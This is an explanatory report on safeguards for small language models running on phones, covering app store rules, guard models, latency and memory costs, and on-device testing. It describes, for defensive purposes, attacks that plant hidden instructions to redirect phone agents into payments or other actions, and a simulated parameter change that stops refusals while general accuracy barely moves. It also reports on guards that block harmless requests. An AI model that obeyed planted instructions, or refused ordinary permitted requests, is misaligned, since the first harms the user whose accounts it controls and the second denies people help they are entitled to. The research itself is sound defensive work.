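An app maker who ships an open-weight model still has to follow the app store's rules. Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps to prevent prohibited content, such as content that facilitates child abuse, and to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. The policy makes no exception for local models, and Google (2024) warns that it can reject or remove apps that break the rules.

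The homework helper would have to comply with Google's reporting rule, because a chatbot is its main feature. An offline app could do so by storing each report until the phone reconnects. But Google exempts apps that only summarise documents and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as by suggesting email drafts. An invented fact in a summary of a medical letter could do as much harm as one in a chat.

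The policy also covers content rather than actions. Google's examples of violations include scam recordings, false election content and malicious code, but not an assistant that deletes the wrong files.

Google's *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* advises app makers to test their apps and consider filters, and links to guides on how to do so, but Google does not ask them for a test result. Users cannot tell whether an app maker has followed this advice carefully or hardly at all.

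Apple's agreement with developers requires those who use its built-in model to "maintain reasonable guardrails", according to a copy of the clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. The clause covers Apple's model, so it would not apply to an app that ships Gemma or Qwen instead.

### The case for privacy

The lack of oversight is partly deliberate, for good reasons. People ask chatbots about illness, debt, abuse at home and thoughts of suicide, and some may not ask if they fear that a company will store the question. A company also can't leak conversations it doesn't store.

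Zhang and Couque give the example of a keyboard that suggests replies to messages. The model has to read the conversation to make a useful suggestion, but AICore lets the keyboard offer one without receiving the conversation itself. AICore also handles each request separately and has no direct internet access. For most users, the benefit of having someone check the suggestions would be far too small to justify sending every private message to a server.

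Privacy is an even stronger concern for assistants that operate a phone. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026), in *MobileGrail*, point out that their existing safeguards mostly rely on large cloud models, which receive every screen the assistant sees, including payments, messages and medical records.

Running a model locally doesn't make the whole app private. The app may have internet access and could upload the conversation. A model file can't prevent this, although Google writes that Gemma 4 "ensures your data never leaves the device". The snooker app runs Apple's model on the phone but searches the developer's server for player data. Google also offers developers a hybrid system that sends requests to its cloud models when Gemini Nano is unavailable.

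An app can also have safeguards while protecting privacy. A filter on the phone can screen a request without sending it anywhere, and an app maker can test the model on prepared questions without reading anyone's conversations. Privacy conflicts mainly with logging and action against accounts, because these require a company to know what a particular person asked.

### Finding room for a guard model

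A 4-bit guard model of about 0.5 GB can run on an ordinary Android phone, as *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) demonstrated.

But half a gigabyte can be a lot on a phone in daily use. In *Nexus*, Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026) measured an 8 GB phone with other apps open and found only 2.7 to 2.9 GB of memory free. Their software would not load a model that needed about 2.5 GB, because it reserves 450 MB for the system. On that phone, a half-gigabyte guard would take about a fifth of the memory available for AI.

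The guard also takes time. On the same phone, a 0.8-billion-parameter model processed 60 to 74 input tokens per second. At that speed, a guard of similar size would take four to five seconds to check a 300-token answer. The app could make the user wait, or check the answer in pieces and risk showing the start of a harmful one.

Smaller classifiers avoid most of this delay. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) describes a filter that checks requests on a smartphone in about 135 milliseconds on average. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained several small classifiers to copy the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 8B on about 97,000 prompts. One takes about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor, though that figure is not from a phone.

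On adversarial text, these classifiers matched Llama Guard within the margin of error. The smallest one that generates its verdict as text wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard did better on the researchers' cleaner reference set. But although it was the best teacher model they tried, it scored only 0.517 out of 1 for sorting prompts into the right categories. The classifiers are not designed to detect jailbreaks or hidden instructions, so an app that reads web pages or documents would need another safeguard against them.

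### A full set of checks around a small model

SafeShield, a system that Zhou and colleagues built around Qwen3 4B, screens the request, identifies what the user wants, looks up supporting documents if necessary, and checks the answer before releasing it. The researchers compared it with Qwen3 4B alone and with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
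|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B alone | 69.0% | 98.5% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| With SafeShield | 88.0% | 89.5% |

SafeShield blocked many more harmful prompts than the model did alone, but also seven times as many harmless ones. At these rates, if an app received 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, SafeShield would block 19 more harmful requests than the model alone and about 890 more harmless ones. That could be acceptable in an app for children, but most people would soon stop using a general assistant that did this.

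If memory is limited, an app maker should probably start by screening requests. On a separate set of 400 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 15.75% of the time against the model alone and 0.25% of the time against the full system. Removing the check on requests raised the rate to 6.75%, while removing the check on answers made no difference. The answer check is still useful because an innocent question can get a harmful answer. These cases were also harder for SafeShield, which handled only 84 of 120 correctly in a broader test.

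Zhou and colleagues did not test SafeShield on a phone. It would be hard to run in full there because one of its checks generates several versions of an answer to see whether they agree, which multiplies the computation.

SafeShield also logs each decision and the rule that triggered it. On a phone, this log could restore some of the oversight that a hosted service has. But the published example records include the user's prompt, so anyone who picked up the phone might be able to read it. A more private version could store only the type of decision and the rule, and ask the user before sending anything.

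### When the model can act

Small models increasingly do more than write text. At the Pixel event, Google showed its Functional Gemma model switching Wi-Fi on and off and opening maps on command. *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes offline agents that can also control smart-home devices. AICore now has a tool for building agents that take several steps in a row.

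An agent's mistake with Wi-Fi settings is easy to undo, but a mistaken payment or a deleted photo may not be. An agent can go wrong by misunderstanding the user or by obeying instructions that someone has hidden in a web page, message or advertisement. Hidden instructions are especially dangerous on a phone, where the agent may have access to the user's bank account, contacts and messages.

*MobileGrail* describes a guard with about 2 billion parameters that checks each action before the agent carries it out. A user might ask the agent to send money to a friend whose number is in a chat. The agent reads the number at the second step and chooses a recipient at the sixth. By then the chat is no longer on the screen, so the guard can't check the recipient from the screen alone.

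The guard therefore keeps a short record of what the user has authorised, which instructions came from untrusted content and what the agent has already done. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helped on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not. An earlier version of the guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, but in only 7 without the record of what the user had authorised.

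They then tried the guard on 110 tasks from GhostEI-Bench, in which an attacker plants misleading content on the phone.

| Outcome | Agent alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the user's task | 48 | 58 |
| Attack fully succeeded | 13 | 3 |
| Attack partly succeeded | 12 | 18 |
| Failed for other reasons | 37 | 31 |

Partial successes rose because the guard often interrupted attacks after they had begun. The agent completed more tasks with the guard because it could return to the user's request after the guard blocked an attack. The result is promising, but the agent was Qwen3.8 27B, which is far too large for most phones. An agent small enough to run on a phone with the guard might make more mistakes or be easier to mislead.

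The guard also needs considerable time and memory. Its 4-bit version took a median of 4.7 seconds per action on a phone with a fast, recent processor, so a task with 20 actions would take about a minute and a half longer. It used 3.67 GiB of memory, more than Shekar and colleagues' phone had free. On the researchers' own benchmark, this version let through 19.0% of harmful actions and interrupted 14.3% of harmless tasks. A version based on a smaller model used only 1.10 GiB, but even before compression it stopped fewer than 60% of harmful actions.

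*NetInjectBench* (2026) also tests how models respond to untrusted instructions. It puts three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters through 80 attack scenarios each, with instructions planted in material that a network-management agent reads. The tools are simulated, so the test records which action a model chooses without risking real equipment. Zhang and colleagues also list several published safety benchmarks for agents on phones and computers, including MobileSafetyBench and OS-Harm.

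The developers of Gemma 4, MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-2B report none of these results. Their tool-use scores don't distinguish harmless failures from damaging ones. Accidental data loss seems to be the least tested of these risks.

It would not be hard to measure how often a small model changes or deletes something the user hadn't asked it to touch. *MobileGrail* introduces 32 test apps that record the effect of every action, including payments and commands to a simulated car. A developer could give the model ordinary tasks in a similar environment and count the unrequested changes and deletions.

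### Damaged parameters

A model file on a phone can also change after the developer tests it. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, simulated damage to a small, carefully chosen set of parameters in Llama 2 7B. After they altered 0.19% of the parameters, the model stopped refusing about half of 100 harmful requests. Its accuracy on general questions barely changed, from 52.2% to 51.6%, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss the problem.

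The danger to real phones is much less certain. In a model of this size, 0.19% is about 13 million parameters, and Karamat and Chamon chose them by analysing the model. Random damage from a faulty memory chip would be unlikely to hit the same parameters. The researchers did not cause any of the damage through hardware, and they counted refusals with an unreliable keyword search.

An app can protect the stored file with little computation by occasionally comparing the file's checksum with the original's. This would not detect changes to the copy in the phone's working memory, and it would not help if an attacker could also replace the app.

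### Testing on the phone itself

Most safety tests run on a server, but the user's copy of the model may run on a different processor with different software. Shekar and colleagues built Nexus, a system that can test the copy on the device. A server sends the phone a list of questions, the phone runs them through its copy of the model, and an app returns the answers along with the speed and battery temperature.

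The researchers ran the same 8-bit file of Qwen3.5 0.8B on a phone and a server. The results matched on 171 of 180 questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The model answered 70 correctly on the phone and 73 on the server. It always chose its most probable next word, so the researchers attribute the nine differences to small variations in how the two processors do arithmetic.

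This is encouraging for app makers because it suggests that testing the exact file on a server is a good guide to how the model will behave on the phone. But the result covers only one phone and one model, and none of the questions tested refusals. A model that is close to complying with a harmful request could be more sensitive to such variations than one answering a school science question.

In *Nexus*, a model counts as safe if it fits in memory and won't crash the phone. This definition doesn't cover what the model writes, so a model that meets it could still encourage self-harm. The researchers had reason to worry about crashes, since one of their phones became unrecoverable after they ran Llama 2 7B on it, though they have not reproduced the damage. In tests on simulated devices, all 17 model-device combinations that Nexus rated as fitting loaded successfully.

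The same system could test content if the server sent harmful requests and a reliable judge read the answers. Nexus currently checks each answer for an expected word or pattern, which would be too crude to detect refusals. Testing would also be slow. At about 21 tokens per second, the phone's rate when warm, 500 answers of 300 tokens each would take two hours, and ten answers to each request would take about 20 hours.

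An app maker could run the full test on a server and repeat a sample of it on a few phones it owns, including after each system update. This would check the model file and software that run on phones without putting harmful text on users' phones or collecting anything they wrote. The app maker would still depend on users' reports to learn what goes wrong in real conversations.

### On-device risks and published tests

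The last column covers the published documents for Gemma 4, MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-2B.

| Risk | Evidence | Test published by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with no filter | Strong: outside studies find them in many small models, at very different rates | Gemma 4: tested without filters, no figure. Others: none |
| A compressed copy that refuses less often | Good, but the effect varies from copy to copy | None |
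| Harmless requests blocked | Good: SafeShield's results, the audit of Apple's model and complaints from app developers | Gemma 4: low unjustified refusals, no figure. Others: none |
| Hidden instructions that redirect an agent | Good for larger agents, little for phone-sized ones | None |
| Wrong actions or lost data without an attacker | Weak: high failure rates on tool tasks, but no count of damaging failures | Tool-use scores only |
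| Damaged parameters | Weak: one simulation on an older 7-billion-parameter model | None |
| A model that crashes or damages the device | Limited: one unexplained phone failure, and memory tests on simulated devices | Gemma 4: memory sizes only |
| Failures that nobody reports | Follows from the lack of central logs; nobody has measured how many there are | None |
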